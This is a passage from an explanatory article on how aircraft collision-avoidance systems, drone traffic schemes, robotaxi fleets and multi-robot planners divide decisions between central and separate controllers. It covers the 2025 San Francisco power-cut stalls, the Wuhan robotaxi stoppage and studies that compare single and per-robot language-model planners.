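Engineers also changed the logic. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that monitoring of the previous version had revealed problems with reversals and with the order "adjust vertical speed", which meant climb or descend more slowly. Many crews did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaces this order with "level off" and improves reversals when one aircraft is following the other up or down, according to a booklet from the FAA, the American aviation regulator. At Überlingen, the newer logic could have told the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev continued down. Since December 2015, Europe has required version 7.1 on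 all aircraft that must carry the system, according to the FAA.

Reversals also carry a risk. If the Tupolev's crew had obeyed the original "climb" instruction just as the Boeing reversed, both aircraft would have been climbing. Vehicles that all switch routes at once have the same problem, but the aircraft would have had only seconds to correct it.

ACAS X, a newer family of systems, replaces many of the hand-written rules with a table calculated in advance. Its designers assign a penalty to each outcome and use a model of how aircraft and pilots may behave to find the order with the lowest expected penalty. For example, a collision might carry a penalty of 10,000 points and an order to the crew 20. If the risk of collision is 0.1% without an order and 0.01% with one, the expected penalty is 10 points for waiting and 21 for giving the order, so the system waits. A few seconds later, the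 risks may be 1% and 0.05%. The expected penalties are then 100 and 25, so the system gives the order. The model can allow for slow or missing responses from pilots, but the result depends on how realistic the model is and on the penalties the designers choose.

### How often crews comply

The rule protects an aircraft only if its crew follows it. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar data from more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. For some types of advisory, crews responded correctly only about a third of the time. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, published by the international associations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), reports that in the study's first results, crews followed 38% of the advisories correctly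 and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a descending aircraft needs time to start climbing. Michalski and Drozdowski later added a second method that allows for this. Their article on the first results, *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA*, reports that compliance was much better after 12 seconds (a third of the time available at Überlingen), although crews were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

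A wrong response is less likely to cause a collision when the other aircraft has no TCAS order to follow. In the study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, both aircraft received a TCAS order in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters. Aircraft whose crews followed the order generally passed with more vertical separation, but FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol acknowledged it could not show a statistically significant effect on safety.

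The study did not investigate why crews failed to comply, but lack of practice is one plausible reason. The data contain about one initial advisory for every 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year might expect one every ten years. *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots trained for the less common orders, such as climbing through the other aircraft's height, only about 30% of the time. Crews may also hesitate to depart from a controller's clearance, a danger that official guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation mentions. Some Airbus aircraft avoid the delay by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

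### Drones: approve the plan, then avoid what it missed

A controller cannot talk to hundreds of delivery drones, so drone traffic systems do most of the central work before take-off. Under a widely used technical standard, an operator's service provider describes each flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. It then does the following:

1. It looks up which other providers have flights planned in the same area.
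2. It gets the details from those providers and checks for overlaps.
3. It changes the plan if necessary and registers it, together with the current version number of every nearby plan.

The version numbers prevent two providers from approving conflicting plans at the same moment. If another plan has changed since a provider's check, the numbers no longer match, and the provider has to check again. The several planners coordinate through one shared record. In July 2024, the FAA authorised the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to use this kind of system to share airspace near Dallas while flying beyond their operators' sight.

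In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules for such flights, known as Part 108, to replace most case-by-case permissions. Under the proposal, operators would coordinate flights in advance through approved service providers, and drones would have to detect and avoid other aircraft in flight. Drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but would usually have priority over those that don't. This order of precedence can be hard to follow in flight, because the pilot of a small aeroplane may not see a drone in time to give way.

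The rules for the European Union's system, U-space, have applied since January 2023, but only in areas that a member state designates. Service providers there must authorise each flight and supply information about nearby traffic. Special operations, such as police flights, have priority, and otherwise requests are handled first come, first served. If the traffic information shows a danger of collision, the drone's operator must act on it. Where U-space lies in controlled airspace, air traffic control can temporarily close part of it to drones to let a crewed aircraft through.

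Advance approval covers only recorded hazards. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. A drone must therefore be allowed to leave its approved airspace to avoid an obstacle, and its provider must warn the other providers when it does. With an automatic warning of this kind, the controller in Zurich would have learned of the Boeing's descent within seconds.

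Even if on-board avoidance takes priority over the plan, two drones avoiding each other still need to coordinate their manoeuvres. TCAS units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Versions of ACAS X for drones can also coordinate, but two drones with incompatible avoidance systems may both turn the same way.

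## Why have robotaxi fleets blocked streets?

When a driverless car's software can't determine whether it is safe to continue, the car can stop, unlike an aircraft in flight. One stopped car may only narrow a street, but several can close it. The cars in a fleet share software, a phone network and a small team of human helpers, so a single event can stop many of them at once.

### Who decides what in a robotaxi fleet

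Each car in a robotaxi fleet plans its own driving but relies on several things that the whole fleet shares.

| Part | What it does | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| On-board planner | Steers, brakes and decides when to enter a junction | One car stops or drives badly |
| Central dispatcher | Matches cars to passengers and calls cars back to the depot | Cars get no new trips |
| Shared software and maps | Give every car the same rules and the same picture of the streets | Every car can make the same mistake |
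| Remote assistance | Answers a car's question about a situation it can't judge | Cars wait for answers |
| Fallback stop | Brings a car to rest when it can't continue safely | A car keeps driving when it shouldn't |

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, employs "fleet response" agents who answer questions from its cars, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The agents don't normally steer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a car contacts the team when it is unsure how to proceed, a person sends back the safest action, and the car typically carries on. The agent's answer is weaker than an air traffic controller's order, because the car still does the driving. But if a car won't move until it gets an answer, the central office in effect has a veto over whether it moves.

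Standards call the result of a fallback stop a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects that the main industry standard's definition sets no minimum for how safe the stopped car must be. He says a car that simply pauses in a busy lane to wait for help, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than Waymo claims, one in which cars may depend on a person to take over.

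### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

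The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own depots have lost power |
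| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | Fire crews set out for another fire; a Waymo car blocks the way of one unit |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about that car |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |

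Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one robotaxi, and in seven a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle. The SFMTA considers these figures too low because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork.

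The two filings don't fully agree. Waymo describes no notable problems in the first hours of the power cut, but firefighters had to move a car at 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were phoning the hotline from about 3 p.m. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four.

Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages, an average of almost two for each of the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. After a public hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrongly wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled. The figure comes from Waymo's count of stoppages. The Voice of San Francisco's report on the same hearing gives the same total for stoppages and notes that some cars had several.

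A stoppage in this count is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says its total may also include ordinary waits in heavy traffic. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to the SFCTA, people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, though Waymo points out that some of those cars had parked out of the way.

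None of these figures distinguishes a two-minute stop from an hour-long one, and Waymo declined to give the durations at the hearing. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first withheld even the number of stoppages. Before a 2024 decision by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), companies had to report collisions but not detailed information on stoppages. The city's records are therefore the best evidence of harm, and they show that at least one ambulance and two fire crews lost time.

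### How a queue for help grows

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Even if all of them had been on duty and working only for San Francisco, each would have had about 12 cars to look after. That level of staffing may be enough when cars rarely send requests for help, because one person can answer many short requests in an hour. It can quickly become far too low when all the cars start sending requests more often.

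In an example with invented numbers, a fleet has 800 cars, and its staff can clear 10 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every four hours. The fleet makes about 3.3 requests a minute, so the staff are busy only a third of the time. During a power cut, each moving car asks every 20 minutes. The fleet now makes 40 requests a minute, and the queue starts to grow by 30 a minute.

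The growth slows down because a waiting car makes no new requests. If W cars are waiting, the others make

(800 − W) / 20 requests per minute

The queue stops growing when this rate equals the 10 requests that the staff clear each minute, at W = 600. Each car then waits 600/10 = 60 minutes.

| Minutes since the power cut | Cars waiting | New requests per minute | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|---|
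| 0 | 0 | 40 | None |
| 10 | 236 | 28 | 24 min |
| 20 | 379 | 21 | 38 min |
| 60 | 570 | 12 | 57 min |
| Eventually | 600 | 10 | 60 min |

Only 200 cars are still moving, because the staff can serve at most 200 cars that each send a request every 20 minutes. This number doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. If the company had 2,000 cars, 200 would still be moving and the other 1,800 would each wait three hours. The next table compares ways to shorten the queue.

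| Change | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 | 60 min |
| Twice as many staff | 400 | 400 | 20 min |
| Each moving car asks half as often | 400 | 400 | 40 min |
| Half the fleet stays at the depot | 200 | 200 | 20 min |
| Each moving car asks only every two hours | Nearly all | Few | Short |

Keeping cars at the depot helps most if the company does it early. Once a car is waiting in a junction, it can't return to the depot until staff answer its request. In the example, staff would need an hour to clear 600 requests even if no car sent another. Cars returning to the depot may also have to cross more dark junctions. This may be why San Francisco received so many reports in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service.

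### Waymo's fixes and Smith's criticism

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can also mark a whole region as having a power cut. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at the hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

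One central message replaces hundreds of separate confirmations by staff, and each car makes the final decision. The number of staff no longer limits how many cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, so this should work for a much larger fleet. But the confirmations were meant to catch a car's mistakes, and without them, a mistake that all the cars share could go unnoticed for longer.

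The fix also covers only power cuts. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed the December jams on an "operational management failure" in handling a surge of requests, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. If he is right, a surge with another cause could produce the same queue. Waymo told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and was creating a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It did not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

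Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their connection or rejected the assistants' advice, or that the company might have managed the queue badly. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last possibility. Smith's main criticism, however, concerns robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, as seen in photographs. To clear such a jam, staff may have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

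Suppose car A is waiting for an answer in the middle of a junction, and car B is waiting for one behind it. If B's answer comes first, B still can't move. By the time A leaves, the traffic may have changed so that B has to ask again. In the 800-car example, if a quarter of all answers are wasted like this, the staff clear only 7.5 requests a minute. Only 150 cars keep moving, and the other 650 are stuck for an average of 87 minutes. Smith similarly warned that managing requests poorly could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

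A central program could reduce the waste by ranking requests by how many vehicles are stuck behind each car. This would need little new information, since the dispatcher already tracks every car's position. It could have helped in December, when six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports both cases.

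### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of busy roads in Wuhan. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Police attributed the stops to a "system failure" and said nobody was injured. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

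The police statement did not establish the cause. A Chinese press account from July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stops to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered each car's fallback and made it stop where it was. It also reports that there were several rear-end collisions and that passengers got no effective help from the emergency buttons and on-board phones. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

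This explanation is plausible because a lost connection could affect many cars within minutes. But the article gives no source for it. When the first reports came out, the investigation was still under way and neither Baidu nor the police had confirmed the explanation, so it is a probable cause at most. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. If every car had lost its connection and followed the same rule, more of them might have stopped in traffic. Perhaps only part of the network failed, or many cars were parked at the time.

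If the account is correct, hiring more remote assistants would not have helped, because the cars couldn't reach them. The cars would have had to handle the lost connection themselves. A car's cameras and brakes still work without a connection, so it could drive on to a lay-by or a side street before stopping. That carries some risk, since the car must drive a few hundred metres more without remote help. Stopping at once may be safer for a single car on a quiet road, but it is a poor rule when 100 cars on a ring road lose their connection at the same time.

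Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. After 100 days it had not resumed, and most of the cars stood under covers in remote car parks.

### A queue behind a broken-down car

On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a firework display at the Golden Gate Bridge jammed the north of San Francisco. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in and around the Presidio, a large park next to the bridge. Many people nearby lost phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that some of the cars ran out of charge while idling and blocked traffic for hours. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion".

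The congestion only partly explains the blockage. SFist (2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that a line of Waymo cars waited behind a disabled Waymo car near the park instead of driving round it. Human drivers slowly realised that the line wasn't moving and overtook the cars one by one.

Waymo's statement doesn't explain why its cars waited. One likely reason is that a broken-down car in a traffic jam looks much like a car waiting its turn, just as a deadlocked robot looks like one in a slow queue. Each robotaxi that joined the line would also have made it look more like ordinary traffic to the next one. If the company could tell that the first car was disabled, and if the phone network was working, it could have told the others to pass.

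Koopman told ABC7 that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Both problems may have played a part that night. The flat batteries were easier to prevent. An electric car in a jam still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these drew a hypothetical 3 kilowatts, a car with 9 kilowatt-hours left would last three hours. A dispatcher that monitors every car's charge could send cars with low batteries away from a big event in advance.

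### One car, several cars or a shared cause

A single robotaxi can block a street without any wider failure of the fleet. The Miami New Times reports that a Waymo car in Miami reached the edge of its service area and stopped diagonally across a slip road, where its passenger was stuck for 45 minutes. No other robotaxi was involved. The same article describes a video from Miami Beach in which two Waymo cars stand motionless at a junction, both apparently trying to turn. Traffic builds up until one of them turns right. Either car would probably have managed the turn alone, so the fault lay in how they interacted.

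Many cases combine several kinds of fault. In December 2025, two empty Waymo cars touched at low speed while one was turning round in a dead-end street in San Francisco. Both stopped, and a third couldn't get past (California Insider, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). The cars touched because their planners failed to keep them clear of each other, and they blocked the street because each then correctly made a fallback stop.

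In Atlanta, Waymo cars repeatedly circled in a residential cul-de-sac. When residents put up a traffic-calming figure, a dozen or more cars backed up there, according to BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*. Something the cars shared, perhaps a map or a routing rule, had probably sent them all to the same place, where they got in each other's way. In a harmless case from 2024, Waymo cars in a San Francisco car park kept neighbours awake by honking at one another. Waymo had programmed each car to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to it, which made sense on the street but not in a car park full of Waymo cars.

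| Kind of fault | Example | Smallest test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | The car stopped on the Miami slip road | One car |
| Interaction | The standoff in Miami Beach | Two cars with the same software |
| Shared cause | The backlog in San Francisco; probably the lost connection in Wuhan | A full-sized fleet with its staff and network under load |

A company can run the first two tests on a closed track, but it can only simulate the third or wait for it to happen. This is one reason fleets can drive millions of miles before this kind of weakness appears.

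### The events of November 2026

Cars that run the same software can also repeat the same driving mistake. In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). If three human drivers had made this mistake separately, it would suggest that the signs were unclear. Because the Waymo cars all ran the same program, their mistake may only show that the program reads such signs badly.

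A company can correct the software in all its robotaxis at once. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall over closed lanes and junctions under manual control, and carried it out with a software update. But a correction may not solve the problem. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

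On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five still got stuck, according to the mayor, cited in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before remote staff got the car into the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended its service shortly after 11 a.m.

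Six months earlier, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven into floodwater. In November, one of its cars stopped in a flooded crossing and other drivers had to go round it, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Making the cars more cautious about water may have protected passengers but led to more blocked streets, although Waymo hasn't confirmed a connection.

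Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storm, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, and said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Suspending service early is the most reliable way to keep a queue from forming, and only a central office can do it for the whole fleet. It works as long as people have other ways to travel. In a city where many people depend on automated vehicles, withdrawing the fleet before a flood could leave people stranded at home. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that also consider this dependence.

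### What crash rates measure

At the March hearing, Waymo said that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. This is the company's own figure, but the Los Angeles Times also found signs of improving safety in federal data. Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025. The number of accidents can triple while the rate falls by a quarter if the fleet drives four times as far.

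Crash rates don't measure blocked streets. The ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes doesn't appear in them, because there was no collision. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may even improve its company's crash rate while delaying everyone behind it. Although a low crash rate is good evidence about how each car drives, it is therefore almost no help in predicting how the fleet will behave in an emergency.

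Averages also don't show whether cars stop separately or together. Suppose each of 1,000 cars spends 0.1% of its time stopped in traffic. If the stops are independent, one car is stopped at any moment on average, and more than five are stopped at once less than 0.1% of the time. If a shared cause stops all the cars together, all 1,000 are stopped for almost nine hours a year and none are stopped the rest of the time. Each car's average is the same in both cases. A city can handle the independent stops with a few tow trucks, but 1,000 cars stopped at once may block fire engines.

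## Which arrangement does better on the same task?

A fair comparison of one central planner with many separate ones gives both arrangements the same observations, messages, computing time and goals. For example, if the central planner receives images from every robot's camera while each separate planner receives only its own robot's, the experiment measures the combined effect of the extra images and central decisions.

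Suppose each of ten robots has its own planner, and every planner receives all the observations, runs the same program as a central planner would and has as much computing time. Each planner can then calculate the whole joint action and carry out its own robot's part, so the fleet behaves exactly as it would under one central planner. Any difference in performance between centralised and decentralised arrangements must therefore come from limits on observation, communication or computing, or from a difference in the programs. An informative experiment changes one of these factors at a time, but many studies change several.

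### Covering an unknown building

Meriaux, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds*, compared eight ways of sending robots without a map into a building to set up a communication network. By the end, every point on the floor must be in view of a robot or the entrance. Every robot must also be linked to the entrance, directly or through a chain of robots in view of one another. The robots may not lose coverage or connection along the way.

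The best central method, CADENCE, relies on geometry. In a building where all walls meet at right angles, robots standing at every corner that juts into the open space would cover the whole floor. Meriaux and colleagues prove that one such corner on each free-standing obstacle can stay empty. For a floor plan with n corners and h obstacles, this leaves

(n + 2h − 4) / 2

corners to occupy. A square room with a square pillar has eight corners and one obstacle, so three robots are enough. The planner doesn't need the floor plan in advance, because it sends a robot to each corner as the corner comes into view.

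In the best decentralised method, DADENCE, all robots head for the same point at the edge of the known area. Before each step, they announce their intended moves and cancel any that would break the network or leave part of the floor uncovered. If they can't get far enough, another robot enters the building.

The researchers used 300 simulated floor plans of three sizes, with five starting points on each. They could test two methods that learn by trial and error only on the smallest plans because larger ones needed too much computing. Three methods covered every building.

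| Arrangement | Covered every building | Failed in some buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Central | CADENCE; ISDA, which sends robots to random points at the edge of the known area | Two methods that place robots in a regular grid |
| Separate | DADENCE | Virtual forces that push robots apart; two methods learned by trial and error |

CADENCE took about 3,100 fewer time steps than DADENCE on average, a large difference given that the limit was 5,000 to 30,000 steps, depending on the building's size. DADENCE needed fewer robots, with 79 fewer in the building at its peak and about four fewer at the end.

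These differences have little to do with where the decisions were made. CADENCE is faster because each robot has its own destination, while DADENCE saves robots because they share a single destination and keep rearranging themselves. One computer could run DADENCE's rules for the whole team, and DADENCE's robots could work out CADENCE's corners for themselves, since they already share their observations.

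When the central grid methods failed, it was mostly because they filled the floor with robots and ran out of time. Virtual forces left robots stuck where the forces cancelled out. With the learned methods, a robot sometimes stayed at the entrance and kept the rest of the team out. Meriaux and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't reward a system for surviving the loss of its controller, although that ability is one of the main reasons for choosing separate planners.

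### Crowded aisles and spare robots

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) is a dissertation on simulated factory and warehouse robots. It compares policies learned by trial and error with rule-based ways of handling deadlock and with classical path-finding algorithms, the group that includes conflict-based search. The tests used seven families of layouts, from single corridors to a production hall. The learned policies outperformed the rules in complex, congested layouts, especially when the robots had trained centrally and then acted separately. The rules remained competitive in simple or spacious layouts, and they needed less computation.

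One of the learned methods that failed in Meriaux and colleagues' tests also used centralised training. The learned methods could solve the task when trained on one building from one starting point, with at most five to ten robots, but they failed in unfamiliar buildings. This limitation matters more to a rescue team than to a warehouse operator, who can train the robots on the aisles they will use.

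Whether the arrangement matters can also depend on team size. In *Should we get involved?*, Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025) simulated teams of four, six, eight or ten robots dismantling a nuclear site, either alone, with a person collaborating, or with a person intervening. The choice between central and separate planning had a significant effect only when there were few robots. Collaboration shortened the time needed to complete a request and intervention lengthened it, whatever the team size.

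In the central version, one controller had information about all the robots. It estimated each robot's chance of failing at each task and assigned the tasks with the lowest chance of failure first. The two versions differed in both access to information and allocation method, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered in the small teams.

The effect may have disappeared in larger teams because they had spare robots. With four robots, a poor assignment can leave a task waiting for the only suitable robot, but with ten, another suitable robot is probably free. If so, the result would not apply to robots that share a narrow aisle, where each additional robot makes coordination harder.

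### One language model or several?

A large language model can act as a planner if software describes the task and the robots' observations to it in words and turns its reply into an action. Two studies from 2026 compare one model for the whole team with one model per robot, and they reach different conclusions.

*DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) favours separate models. The robot teams combined up to four kinds of robot: a fixed arm, an arm on wheels, a wheeled robot without an arm, and a drone. In simulated homes, the teams had to find and pack objects, sort coloured blocks or make sandwiches. The centralised competitor, COHERENT, uses one model that receives all observations and the full history and chooses every robot's action. The table shows how often the teams completed tasks that did not change partway through.

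| Kinds of robot in the team | One model for all (COHERENT) | GPT-4o for each robot | Qwen3-4B for each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| 3 | 53% | 80% | 78% |
| 4 | 56% | 86% | 96% |

The researchers had further trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 30,390 examples from their own simulated tasks, which gave it an advantage. Separate GPT-4o models without this training still beat COHERENT in 12 of 13 settings in which the goal, the accessible areas or the team changed during the task. In the other setting, a four-robot team lost its drone without warning, and COHERENT succeeded in 52% of runs, compared with 41% for the separate GPT-4o models.

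The winning design is partly centralised and partly decentralised. At the start, the robots describe their abilities, propose ways to divide the work and vote for a leader. The leader guides the whole team with a plan, which it revises after regular discussions, but each robot chooses its own actions. When the researchers removed the leader from the Qwen3-4B version, success fell from 85% to 72% on unchanging tasks and from 80% to 60% when the goal changed. This comparison is more informative than the one with COHERENT because the model and the rest of the design stayed the same.

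COHERENT differs from DynaHMRC in much more than the number of models, including how it presents information and uses past experience. In their list of competitors, Yu and colleagues name the models behind their own two versions but not the one behind COHERENT. The choice of model can matter more than the arrangement. With DynaHMRC's design unchanged, success on unchanging tasks ranged from 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 82% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models now exist, so the percentages are weak evidence of what either arrangement could achieve today.

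In the other study, a single model did better than separate models. In *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026) used two cars in a driving simulator. The cars had to visit two, five or nine places, return to their starting points and stay at least 7 metres apart. Either one model planned both routes or each car had its own model. With separate models, a checking program compared the two routes. If it predicted a conflict, it sent the place and time to one car's model, which planned again while the other car kept its route.

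The single model planned faster, but the gap narrowed as the number of places increased. Routes were of similar length under both arrangements. The reported planning time for the separate models is an average over the two, so their total computing time was about twice that figure. Khatana and colleagues don't name the language model they used, so it is impossible to tell how far it lags behind current ones.

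### Long inputs and long discussions

The amount of text each model processes may explain why the two studies disagree. Language models become less reliable at picking out the relevant facts as the input grows. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 2,227 tokens (words or parts of words) per call for COHERENT and 1,099 for their Qwen3-4B version. But a team with separate models needs a call for every robot, and the robots also have to read one another's messages.

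Suppose the instructions take 600 tokens, each robot's observations and history take 500, and each teammate's message takes 50. With one call to each model per step, the inputs are as follows.

| Robots | Input to one central model | Input to each separate model | Total for all separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,150 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 2,600 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 5,600 | 1,550 | 15,500 |

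With two robots, a central model will probably plan faster, because its input is only slightly longer than a separate model's and it needs no discussion. With ten, its input is more than three times as long as each separate model's, and the risk of overlooking something is greater. Separate models keep their inputs short but use more computing in total. The amount of discussion also grows quickly with team size. If every robot reads an introduction from every other, two robots read two introductions in total and ten read 90. Yu and colleagues tested teams with no more than four kinds of robot and expect that teams of tens would need some hierarchy or a way to filter messages.

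In the driving study, the number of cars stayed at two while the routes became longer. A car can visit nine places in 362,880 different orders, so two such cars have about 132 billion pairs of orders. A language model doesn't work through these one by one, but a single model planning for both cars still has to produce two long routes that fit together. When each car has its own model, each model produces only one route and corrects it if the checking program finds a conflict.

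Conventional central planners can suffer from the same growth. Yu and colleagues also tested a program that searched the robots' joint actions with some human guidance. On the hardest packing tasks, it succeeded every time with two kinds of robot, 11% of the time with three and never with four, while separate GPT-4o models succeeded 28% of the time with two kinds and 56% with four.

The two arrangements also made different mistakes. In one run, COHERENT's estimate of the team's progress was wrong, and all the robots stood idle while an object was still missing. Robots with separate models sent the same message repeatedly, reached for the same object, or waited for a teammate to finish a search they could have joined. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes of both kinds. They may also handle long inputs better, which would help the central arrangement most.

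### A central computer that only stops robots

A central computer can prevent many conflicts without planning any routes. In Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Traffic Lights for Multi-Robot Navigation*, each robot plans its own path and sends it to a central computer, which then does the following:

1. It looks for paths that cross at about the same time and marks each crossing as a temporary intersection.
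2. It groups conflicts that are linked. If robot A conflicts with B, and B with C, all three belong to one group.
3. It ranks the robots near the intersection by their distance from its centre and lets the nearest one go. It stops any other robot whose path conflicts with that of a robot already cleared.

Robots from different suppliers could use this system without sharing a rule about which one goes first at a door, as long as each can report its path and obey a stop command.

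Gupta and colleagues tested teams of up to ten robots in a simulated square room with 16 pillars, both with the central computer (the mixed arrangement) and without it. They report 50 runs for each team size under each arrangement, although the captions of their graphs give 500. The largest difference was with eight robots, when 96% reached their goals within 135 seconds with the central computer and 81% did so without it. No robots collided under either arrangement.

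The study reports how often robots planned a new path after being stuck for three to six seconds, which is the closest it comes to a deadlock rate. With eight robots, the purely separate planners replanned four times as often. The count includes robots that were only held up for a few seconds, so it probably overstates the number of true deadlocks.

Waiting at virtual lights slowed the robots on average when there were five or more. With nine or ten, the results also became less predictable. So many conflicts were linked that the computer sometimes treated most of the room as one intersection and stopped robots far from any real conflict.

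The experiment changed both communication and control. Robots without the central computer had only their laser scanners and did not receive other robots' planned paths. A third version, in which the robots broadcast their paths to each other and all applied the nearest-first rule, would show how much of the improvement came from the messages alone.

### Reserving a path through a junction

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone of the University of Texas proposed a stricter kind of central control for automated cars in 2004. A car may not enter a junction until it has reserved its path through it:

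1. The approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed, lane, intended exit and size to a computer at the junction.
2. The computer divides the junction into small tiles and simulates the car's journey, noting which tiles it would occupy at each moment.
3. If another car has already reserved any of those tiles for the same moment, the computer refuses the request. The car slows down and asks again.
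4. Otherwise, the computer reserves the tiles and the car must arrive as promised. If it can't, it cancels and makes a new request.

For example, a car 5 metres long crossing a 4-metre tile at 15 m/s occupies the tile for 0.6 seconds. If it has reserved the tile from 5.0 to 5.6 seconds from now, and a second car on the crossing road requests the same tile from 5.4 to 6.0 seconds, the second request is refused. The second car only needs to arrive 0.2 seconds later, plus a safety margin, so it can slow down slightly instead of stopping.

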